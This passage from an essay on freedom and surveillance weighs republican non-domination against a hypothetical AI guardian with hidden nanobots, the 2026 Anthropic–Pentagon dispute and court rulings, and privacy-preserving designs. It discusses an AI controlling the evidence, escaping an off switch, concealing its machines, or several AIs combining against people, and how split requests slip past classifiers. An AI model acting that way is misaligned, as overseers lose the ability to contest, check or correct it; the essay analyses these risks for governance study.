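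Pettit could reply that only a single agent can dominate, and that an unorganised crowd isn't one. Simpson answers with the example of holidaymakers on a beach who could save a drowning swimmer by forming a human chain. None of them could save him alone, but it would be strange to say that they had no power to save him until they linked arms. Citizens have the same kind of power to resist their government. Pettit's theory needs that power to be real in order to restrain the state, so he must also count it when it threatens a neighbour.

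Another reply is that republicans ask only that nobody be able to interfere with impunity. According to Moen, critics point out that this protection still depends on police and judges, who have wills of their own. Simpson concludes that freedom requires civic virtue, which means people must rely to some extent on one another's good character.

If so, relying on the guardian's good character is a partly familiar kind of dependence, but a much riskier one. Suppose each of the three masters independently has a 1% chance of turning hostile. The chance that at least two of them do is about 0.03%, whereas a single master with the same character has a 1% chance of being dangerous. Real neighbours can incite one another, so the advantage of having several masters is smaller in practice. But members of a mob have to persuade one another to be violent, and someone may object or warn the victim, while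 the guardian can act without persuading anyone.

Some dangers are also so unlikely that it seems odd to count them as limits on freedom. The philosopher Gerald Gaus imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who kept and maintained some nuclear missiles as a hobby through the 1990s. The general never threatened anyone, and Gaus had never heard of him. Gaus accepted that he would have been slightly less safe than he thought, but found it absurd to say that he was less free until the general gave up the missiles.

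Some republicans argue that domination requires a social relationship in which people take account of what the powerful person might do. Bryan (2021), in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, rejects this because a person can depend on someone's choices without knowing it. Bryan accepts that a general who owns nuclear missiles, with nobody checking on them, threatens everyone's freedom, and takes the example as a sign that protections are weak.

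Bryan's argument is stronger in the case of hidden nanobots. If domination required people to take the watcher into account, a guardian that hid its machines would dominate no one until it told them what it could do. But secrecy should make uncontrolled power worse, because people can't contest a power they don't know about.

### Four watchers

The theories differ most clearly over watchers that are very similar. In each case below, the watcher has nanobots everywhere and has never harmed anyone. It either could interfere but doesn't want to, was built so that it cannot want to, can watch but not act, or has an off switch that people can use.

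| Watcher | Pettit and Sparrow | Carter and Kramer | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could interfere, doesn't wish to | People are unfree | Little freedom lost, if interference is very unlikely | Freedom lost, but perhaps for the better |
| Cannot wish to | People may be free, if the limit is real | Almost no freedom lost | Worse, because it would let an atrocity happen |
| Can watch but not act | No domination, unless it informs someone who can act | Depends on who learns what it sees | Little freedom lost, but no protection either |
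| People can switch it off | People are free, if they really control the switch | Depends on how the switch affects the chance of interference | Worse, if people would switch it off to do wrong |

The equipped guardian is the watcher that doesn't wish to interfere. Pettit would liken it to the kindly master and Kramer to the giant, so whether it takes away freedom depends on which example seems closer. People under the guardian can't leave, which makes them like the slave, but they may never need its permission for anything, which would make them like the giant's neighbours.

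Whether a watcher that cannot wish to interfere leaves people free depends on which kinds of interference its designers ruled out. An AI that cannot want to *harm* people could still want to stop them from smoking or climbing mountains. Pettit would regard it as a master, because it would act on its own idea of what is good for them. To avoid dominating anyone, it would have to be unable to want any interference that people hadn't authorised. If engineers can rewrite that limit, they become the masters instead of the AI.

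Sparrow's doubt about whether such a machine would still be an agent is not a serious obstacle. Luck points out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this stops them from being agents. Luck instead dislikes this watcher because, in his story about the aliens, an AI that couldn't wish to interfere would let the attack go ahead. He would therefore prefer the watcher that could interfere but doesn't wish to, while Sparrow's argument implies the opposite ranking.

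A watcher that can do nothing but watch dominates nobody. People may still have lost privacy, depending on whether its watching counts as access. But if the watcher can inform the police, it and the police together can interfere with anyone, like two of Simpson's masters. People who wrongly believe that a silent watcher is an informer can also become as careful as Nora. On the pure negative account they are still free, because nobody is preventing them from doing anything. Pettit would probably agree that nobody dominates them, but they would certainly fail his eyeball test.

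The watcher with a switch is most like the friend with the key to the drinks cupboard, especially if each person can turn off the nanobots in their own home and body. But if there is a single switch for the whole world and the majority controls it, a minority that objects has only an equal vote. Pettit would accept this as a fair share of control, because demanding more would mean dominating everyone else. Simpson's objection applies again, since the majority could keep the watcher on and direct it against the minority. An individual switch also gives people less control if using it would harm them. A patient whose nanobots control her epilepsy, for example, would risk seizures by turning them off.

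### Whether people could contest a far more capable AI

For Pettit and Sparrow, the switch leaves people free only if they could really use it against the watcher's wishes. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government, including Pettit's, tacitly assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. People can contest a decision only if they can tell when something has gone wrong.

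Moderate differences in knowledge don't prevent this. Central bankers know more about money than most politicians, but politicians can look at the inflation rate, question the bankers in public and eventually replace them. Even if the bankers' explanations are obscure, the other checks still work. Rost argues that with a superintelligence the checks would fail together, because they all depend on the overseers' ability to judge its performance for themselves. A formal power to override the AI would help little if people couldn't tell when to use it, or if the AI could get round it.

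Rost assumes that the AI is at least trying to do the job people gave it, so the problem doesn't depend on bad goals. He expects better research tools to help if the AI's reasoning is merely hidden, but not if people could read all of it and still not follow it. In that case, he thinks political philosophers need a new account of what it would mean to contest the AI's decisions.

He considers the objection that democratic standards are bound to condemn an AI that he has defined as far beyond human ability. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions such as central banks and the European Commission, which shows that they aren't rigged in general. But once he has stipulated that the AI outclasses its overseers in every area, it is hard to see how it could have met the standard of non-domination, so his finding applies only to an AI that far ahead.

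Contesting a decision also takes less ability than making it. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can find out that the surgeon removed the wrong kidney. People under the guardian could notice that their neighbours kept disappearing without understanding how it chose them. The guardian is so hard to contest because it controls the evidence. If it says that a missing neighbour was planning a murder, the only recordings are its own. It would also have heard anyone organising to switch it off. A less able watcher that held all the evidence might be nearly as hard to challenge.

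People might also give up control voluntarily. Rost describes legislatures that see an AI perform well in one field and reasonably hand it another. Each decision is democratic, but together they leave human institutions with less and less to do. After 20 years in which the guardian has solved every crime, a country may have no detectives left. It could still switch the guardian off, but few people would dare to because they would then have no police.

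Rost suggests that several AIs with different goals could check one another, though he doesn't analyse this in detail. A second AI with its own nanobots could, for example, confirm or deny that the missing neighbour had planned a murder. But the people would then be in the position of Simpson's slave, safe only as long as the AIs did not combine against them. They would also have to decide which AI to believe, as jurors must choose between two expert witnesses whose science they can't follow.

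## Rules against a purpose and rules against a capability

People can contest today's surveillance systems more easily than they could contest a superintelligence, and they do it mainly through laws and contracts. These can forbid either a purpose or a capability. A rule against a purpose might let the police keep their cameras but forbid them to track protesters. A rule against a capability would take away the cameras, or the software that recognises faces. Purpose rules suit the broad version of the goals thesis, which covers operators' goals as well as an AI's, while capability rules suit the capability thesis.

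### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, over a purpose rule. Anthropic's contracts allowed the military to use Claude for a wide range of national security work but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to add the phrase "any lawful use" to its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the phrase.

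The company refused on 26 February. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, supported lawful foreign intelligence work but argued that where mass domestic surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with AI. His example was that the government can buy personal data without a warrant and use AI to combine it.

Suppose a data broker sells a woman's pharmacy purchases, her phone's location on Sunday mornings and her magazine subscriptions. A detective who bought all three could work out her illness, her religion and her politics in an afternoon. An AI could do the same for everyone in the country, and no single step would break the law. So although Anthropic's contract banned a purpose, Amodei's argument for the ban was about capability, and he didn't need to claim that anyone at the Pentagon meant harm.

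Pentagon officials replied that they had no intention of spying on Americans. Axios' *Scoop* reports that they also said the department should handle national security within the law, without a private company dictating to it. The second point is serious, since Americans can vote out a president but not the head of an AI company. Accepting the first would have required Anthropic to rely on the department's intentions, which the company had declined to do.

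On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. The day before, Amodei had said that the government had never applied this label to an American company.

### The word "intentionally"

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the same day. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes", with a ban on "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Axios pointed out that this wording would have left location records, web browsing and financial data from brokers "up for grabs". After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went back to the Pentagon to strengthen the terms.

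Under the new wording in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI's system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. This prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with data that the government buys. The new terms therefore cover the practice that worried Amodei, but only when it is deliberate.

Critics object to "intentionally" because American intelligence law already allows a lot of surveillance without that sort of intent. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, forbade agencies to target Americans intentionally. But it let them collect foreigners' messages without individual warrants, including messages to and from Americans. Collecting Americans' messages this way is known as incidental collection. Officials could then search the collected messages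 for information about a particular American. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted about 57,000 such searches by the FBI in 2023.

Suppose an analyst lawfully targets 1,000 foreigners, each of whom has corresponded with 20 different Americans. The system now holds messages from 20,000 Americans whom nobody set out to watch. If the analyst asks an AI to map the foreigners' networks, it may also describe the Americans' friendships and opinions, and the analyst could still truthfully say that the purpose was foreign intelligence.

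OpenAI's answer relies mostly on safeguards other than the word. Its models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI controls, including classifiers (programs that flag forbidden requests). OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. The contract refers to surveillance law as it stands today, so loosening the law would not let the Pentagon do more, and OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it. The Pentagon has also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the system without a new agreement. OpenAI says it is confident that mass surveillance of Americans "cannot happen" under these arrangements.

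Most of these are limits on capability, and they are more reassuring than a promise about intentions. But they are weakest against incidental collection. A classifier should catch a request to list everyone who attends a mosque in Ohio, but would have much more trouble with 50 separate requests that each look like ordinary foreign intelligence. Cleared staff might notice the pattern, but secrecy would make it hard for them to tell the public.

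Adding the word "effect" to the contract could close part of the gap. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems that have either the "objective" or the "effect" of distorting people's behaviour. A contract drafted in the same way would forbid uses that had the effect of monitoring Americans, whatever the analyst intended. The Pentagon might reasonably object that almost any foreign intelligence work has this effect to some degree, so the contract would also need to specify how much was acceptable and what analysts must delete.

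### A capability argument against Anthropic

Hegseth made his designation formal on 3 March, and three days later his department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in the spring, as PBS News' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reported, and again on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called the record the government had produced to justify its actions "slim". She set aside the designation before her and found that it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, which is a finding about the government's motive. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic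 blacklist*, 2026).

The other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing things the company doesn't want. These restrictions had blocked tasks for government users more than once. A dispute over whether Anthropic's terms covered a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

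This is largely a capability argument, and the court used it against Anthropic. The company's power over the model, together with evidence that the restrictions had already got in the way, was enough for the majority, which did not need to find that the company wanted to harm the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, was far more critical of Hegseth.

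The statute can support either view. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. The first two items suggest an enemy, but the last could cover any supplier that can change its own software. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic complains that the ruling gives the Secretary power over all contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

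Anthropic filed that petition on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

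Each side used the argument that suited it. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to trust its lawful purposes but would not trust a supplier that could restrict the military's tools. Anthropic distrusted what the government could do with AI, but objected when the court gave so little weight to the company's lack of bad motives. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because a supplier's power over the military differs from the government's power over citizens. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to replace Claude, whereas Americans can't so easily replace the government that watches them. But a model that stops working during a military operation could get people killed well before the 180 days are up.

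Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's view that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. But OpenAI also keeps "full discretion" over its safety software, so it too could block a task. The main difference is that OpenAI accepted the phrase about lawful purposes. The ruling also creates a problem for anyone who hopes AI models will refuse illegitimate surveillance, because a government can now argue that a supplier should be excluded because it can make its model refuse.

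### How courts treat power that nobody has used

The Supreme Court considered the police's power to use geofence warrants, which order a company to hand over data about every phone near a crime scene. In May 2019 a man with a gun took $195,000 from a credit union in Virginia. Police got a geofence warrant, and Google gave them anonymous records for 19 people who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. Officers chose nine of these people and received two hours of their movements, then chose three and received their names. One was Okello Chatrie, whom the government charged with the robbery.

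The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed that obtaining the data was a search. In her majority opinion, Justice Elena Kagan based that conclusion on what the data could reveal. The police had a good purpose, catching an armed robber, but it played no part in her reasoning on this point.

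Google's records located a phone to within about 20 metres roughly every two minutes, and could show which floor of a building it was on. The government argued that two hours of movements would reveal little. Kagan replied that even a short period could show who had visited a psychiatrist or gone to a political rally. The government conceded that following someone into a home would probably be a search, but said that Chatrie hadn't gone home. Kagan answered that "Whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds", because officers can't know beforehand what they will find.

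She also rejected the idea that a small request to a huge database is a small intrusion. She reasoned that the government could reach all of a person's movements and then pick the hours it wanted, which she called "a virtual panopticon". This comes close to the capability thesis, but the search took place only when the police obtained the data, and Kagan did not say that Google had searched anyone by storing it.

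Purpose matters again when a court decides whether a search was reasonable. A warrant requires a fair probability that the search will produce evidence of a crime, so officers who are merely curious about who attends a church can't get one. The majority let a lower court decide whether this warrant was valid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately that she would have held at least its second and third steps invalid. Chatrie may still lose, because courts can admit evidence from an unlawful search if it was objectively reasonable for the officers to rely on their warrant.

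Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result on different grounds. He considered the location data to be Chatrie's property, which the government had made Google "rummage through", according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). On this approach, it would not matter how revealing the records were. Neither opinion settles what happens when an agency buys such records, the practice at the centre of Amodei's argument.

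The European Court of Human Rights has gone further and treated some unused powers as an interference with people's rights. In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), a group of German lawyers challenged a law that allowed secret interception of letters and telephone calls. The government said it had never spied on them. The court allowed their case anyway, because people under secret surveillance may never find out and the mere existence of the law threatened everyone it could apply to. It then upheld the law, since independent bodies supervised its use.

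*Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) had a different outcome. Russian law made telephone companies install equipment that gave the security service direct access to calls. Zakharov, an editor in St Petersburg, couldn't prove that anybody had listened to his calls. The court held that he didn't need to show he was personally at risk, because the law covered every telephone user and Russia offered no effective way to challenge surveillance. If Russia had offered one, he would have had to show that something about his situation exposed him to surveillance.

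The court ruled that Russia had violated his right to privacy. Russian officers could intercept calls without showing the telephone company any authorisation, which the court thought left the system especially open to abuse. Germany and Russia both had the power to listen in secret, but the court found only Germany's supervision adequate. This distinction is close to Pettit's view that power over people is objectionable when they don't control it.

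American courts make it harder to challenge a power that might never be used. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702. They feared the government would intercept their conversations with people abroad, and some had flown overseas to avoid using the phone. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that they could not sue because the harm they feared was not "certainly impending".

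Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, listed five things that would all have to happen. The government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, use this particular law to do it, get a court's approval, succeed in intercepting something, and catch the plaintiffs' own conversations. If each were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance of all five would be about 33%. The majority also held that people can't create a right to sue by spending money on air fares to avoid a danger that may not exist. Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that interception was very likely and that this should be enough to let the plaintiffs sue.

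| Case | What the claimant could show | Could the claimant complain? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klass (1978) | A law allowing secret interception | Yes | Law upheld, because of its safeguards |
| Zakharov (2015) | A similar power with poor supervision | Yes | Violation of the right to privacy |
| Clapper (2013) | A well-founded fear of interception | No | No ruling on whether the law was valid |
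| Chatrie (2026) | Police had obtained his data | Yes | A search, but possibly a reasonable one |

The contrast is partly procedural, because *Clapper* decided who could sue, not whether unused power is harmless. But a right does little good if the people it protects can't get into court, and secrecy makes the evidence *Clapper* required very hard to obtain. Snowden's disclosures began about three months after the decision. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the ACLU challenge the NSA's collection of telephone records, because by then the public knew the agency had been collecting nearly all of them.

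People living among the equipped guardian's nanobots could use the same argument if they knew about the nanobots, since nobody would need to speculate about whose conversations the guardian recorded. If the guardian kept the nanobots secret, only the European approach would offer much hope, and people would still need to know that some law or policy allowed the nanobots.

### Bans on purposes and bans on tools

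Article 5 of the AI Act, in force since February 2025, restricts some uses of AI according to their purpose. It bans software that infers people's emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons, but a shop may use the same software on its customers. It also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to look for a kidnapping victim, try to prevent a terrorist attack, or search for a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes. For these uses, police normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority.

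Each of these exceptions is easy to defend on its own. But a city that wants to be able to search for a kidnapped child at short notice needs the cameras and software installed beforehand, and the system has to scan everyone who walks past to find the child. The ban therefore leaves most of the capability in place, along with the risk of function creep. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security, so it doesn't cover the kind of dispute that Anthropic had with the Pentagon.

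Enforcing a purpose rule means finding out why somebody ran a search. If an officer typed "robbery investigation" as the reason, an inspector has to check the case file to find out whether there was a robbery. One of Article 5's bans avoids this problem. It forbids companies to build face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or CCTV, whatever the purpose, so an inspector needs to know only where the pictures came from.

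Some American cities have banned facial recognition itself. San Francisco became the first in 2019, prohibiting its police and other departments from using it. The city soon had to amend the law because employees' iPhones used the technology to unlock. The problem was easy to fix, but it shows that a rule against a capability can also prohibit uses nobody is worried about.

Bans on a tool also tend to miss other ways of getting the same result. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring police forces to run facial recognition searches for them. The following year MIT Technology Review described software from the company Veritone that tracks people through video by their build, hair, clothes and bags. It doesn't analyse faces, so many facial recognition bans don't cover it.

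New Orleans has tried both kinds of rule. It banned police facial recognition in 2020, then in 2022 allowed it for investigating violent crimes. In 2025 the Washington Post reported that a private camera network had been scanning the streets for wanted people since early 2023 and sending automatic alerts to officers' phones, although the city's rules did not allow this. Selinger and Hartzog demand a complete ban because they expect limited permission to grow. One city's experience can't prove them right, but it suggests that a capability is harder to contain once police have permission to use it for some purposes.

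A ban is easier to enforce than a purpose rule when there is something to find, such as a contract, an invoice or a program on a police computer. It loses that advantage when the police can borrow somebody else's program. A law could instead forbid police to obtain or act on an identification made by tracking people's bodies, whoever made it and whatever feature it used. This would stop the borrowing and cover Veritone's software, but lawmakers would have to decide whether it also barred a detective from asking colleagues to look out for a man in a red coat.

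### Designs that limit what a watcher learns

Engineers can also narrow a capability without removing it, most simply by keeping data for only a short time. In Chatrie's case, police applied for their warrant 25 days after the robbery. If Google had deleted location records after 30 days, police could still have found him, but after 14 days the records would have been gone. A legislature could base the limit on how long police usually take to make such requests in serious cases, though it would have to accept that some investigations take longer.

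Google went further in July 2025, when it moved people's location histories from its own servers to their phones. It told the Supreme Court that it can no longer answer geofence warrants for this data. Users can still look up a restaurant they visited last month. Police may still be able to search a suspect's phone, but they can't find out from Google who was near a bank when it was robbed, so a robber may escape. A promise from Google never to misuse centrally stored data would have protected users much less, because a court or a new owner could have overridden it.

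Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, has proposed a design that keeps more of the benefit, in which AI could examine a great deal of data but report only what it was asked to find. A detection dog does this when it checks a suitcase and reveals only whether it smells explosives, while an officer searching the same suitcase would see everything in it, including the owner's letters. With this design, the equipped guardian could look for tumours and kidnappings without anyone learning what a family said at dinner.

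A dog can't read the letters, and nobody can train it to. But an AI that searches conversations for bomb plots has to understand the conversations, and its operator could make it report adultery by changing a line of instructions. The people under surveillance would gain privacy on the access account if the AI's own examination doesn't count as access. They would gain much less on the control account, because they still wouldn't decide what the system looks for.

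Real dogs also make mistakes, some of them caused by their handlers. Lisa Lit and colleagues (2011) had 18 teams of dogs and handlers search rooms that contained no drugs or explosives. They told the handlers that red paper marked a hidden target scent. Handlers reported alerts in most of the searches, and the red paper affected where they reported them. An officer who can adjust an AI's search terms until it produces a suspect can influence the result in a similar way, so a narrow answer isn't necessarily accurate.

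Cryptography can sometimes impose the limit more firmly. In 2010 the FBI searched for two bank robbers by collecting lists of phones that had connected to cell towers near several of the banks. The lists contained more than 150,000 numbers, but investigators needed only the few that appeared repeatedly. Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum (2014) designed a way to find such numbers without revealing the rest to anyone.

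In a simplified version of their method, two independent agencies hold separate secret keys, *a* and *b*. The first agency disguises each phone number *x* by raising it to the power *a*, and the second raises the result to the power *b*. Both use arithmetic in which such powers are hard to undo without the key. Because (*xᵃ*)ᵇ = (*xᵇ*)ᵃ, the order makes no difference, and the same phone always gets the same disguise. The agencies then compare the disguised lists and uncover only the numbers that appear on all of them, which requires both keys.

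Under Google's procedure in Chatrie's case, by contrast, police saw the movements of people who turned out to have no connection with the robbery, including trips to homes, a school and a hospital. The cryptographic method would have hidden those movements from police, but it works only when investigators can state exactly what they are looking for, such as a phone that was near all three banks. A description like "someone who sounds as if they are planning a kidnapping" is too vague for it to use.

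### Making the limits checkable

A limit on what a system reports protects people only if someone other than the system's operator can confirm that the limit exists. Confirming this means checking what the system looks for, what software it runs and what information leaves it.

A court could approve each type of search and sign it with a cryptographic key, and the system could refuse any search without a valid signature. A log that the operator can't alter would let inspectors compare the searches with the approvals. To check what software the system is running, outsiders could use chips that produce a signed fingerprint of their software, which can be matched against a published version. Some chips can already do this, but outsiders would have to trust the manufacturer. Inspectors could also plant harmless test cases, such as a staged conversation about a bomb in a play, and measure how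 often the system gets them wrong.

Even if each answer is only yes or no, an operator who may choose 20 questions can single out one person in a large city, because 20 such answers can distinguish 2²⁰ possibilities, or slightly more than a million. An inspector would therefore also need to limit the number of questions and look for sets of innocent questions that add up to a forbidden one. OpenAI's classifiers face the same difficulty with an analyst's 50 separate requests.

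Deletion is the hardest limit to verify. An operator can show an inspector an empty disk but can't prove that no copy exists elsewhere. Checking that data never left the device is easier, since researchers can take apart a phone or a street camera and watch what it transmits. They couldn't do this with nanobots that nobody can find. A guardian that wanted its limits to be checkable would have to make its machines visible, or at least hand out detectors that other people had built.
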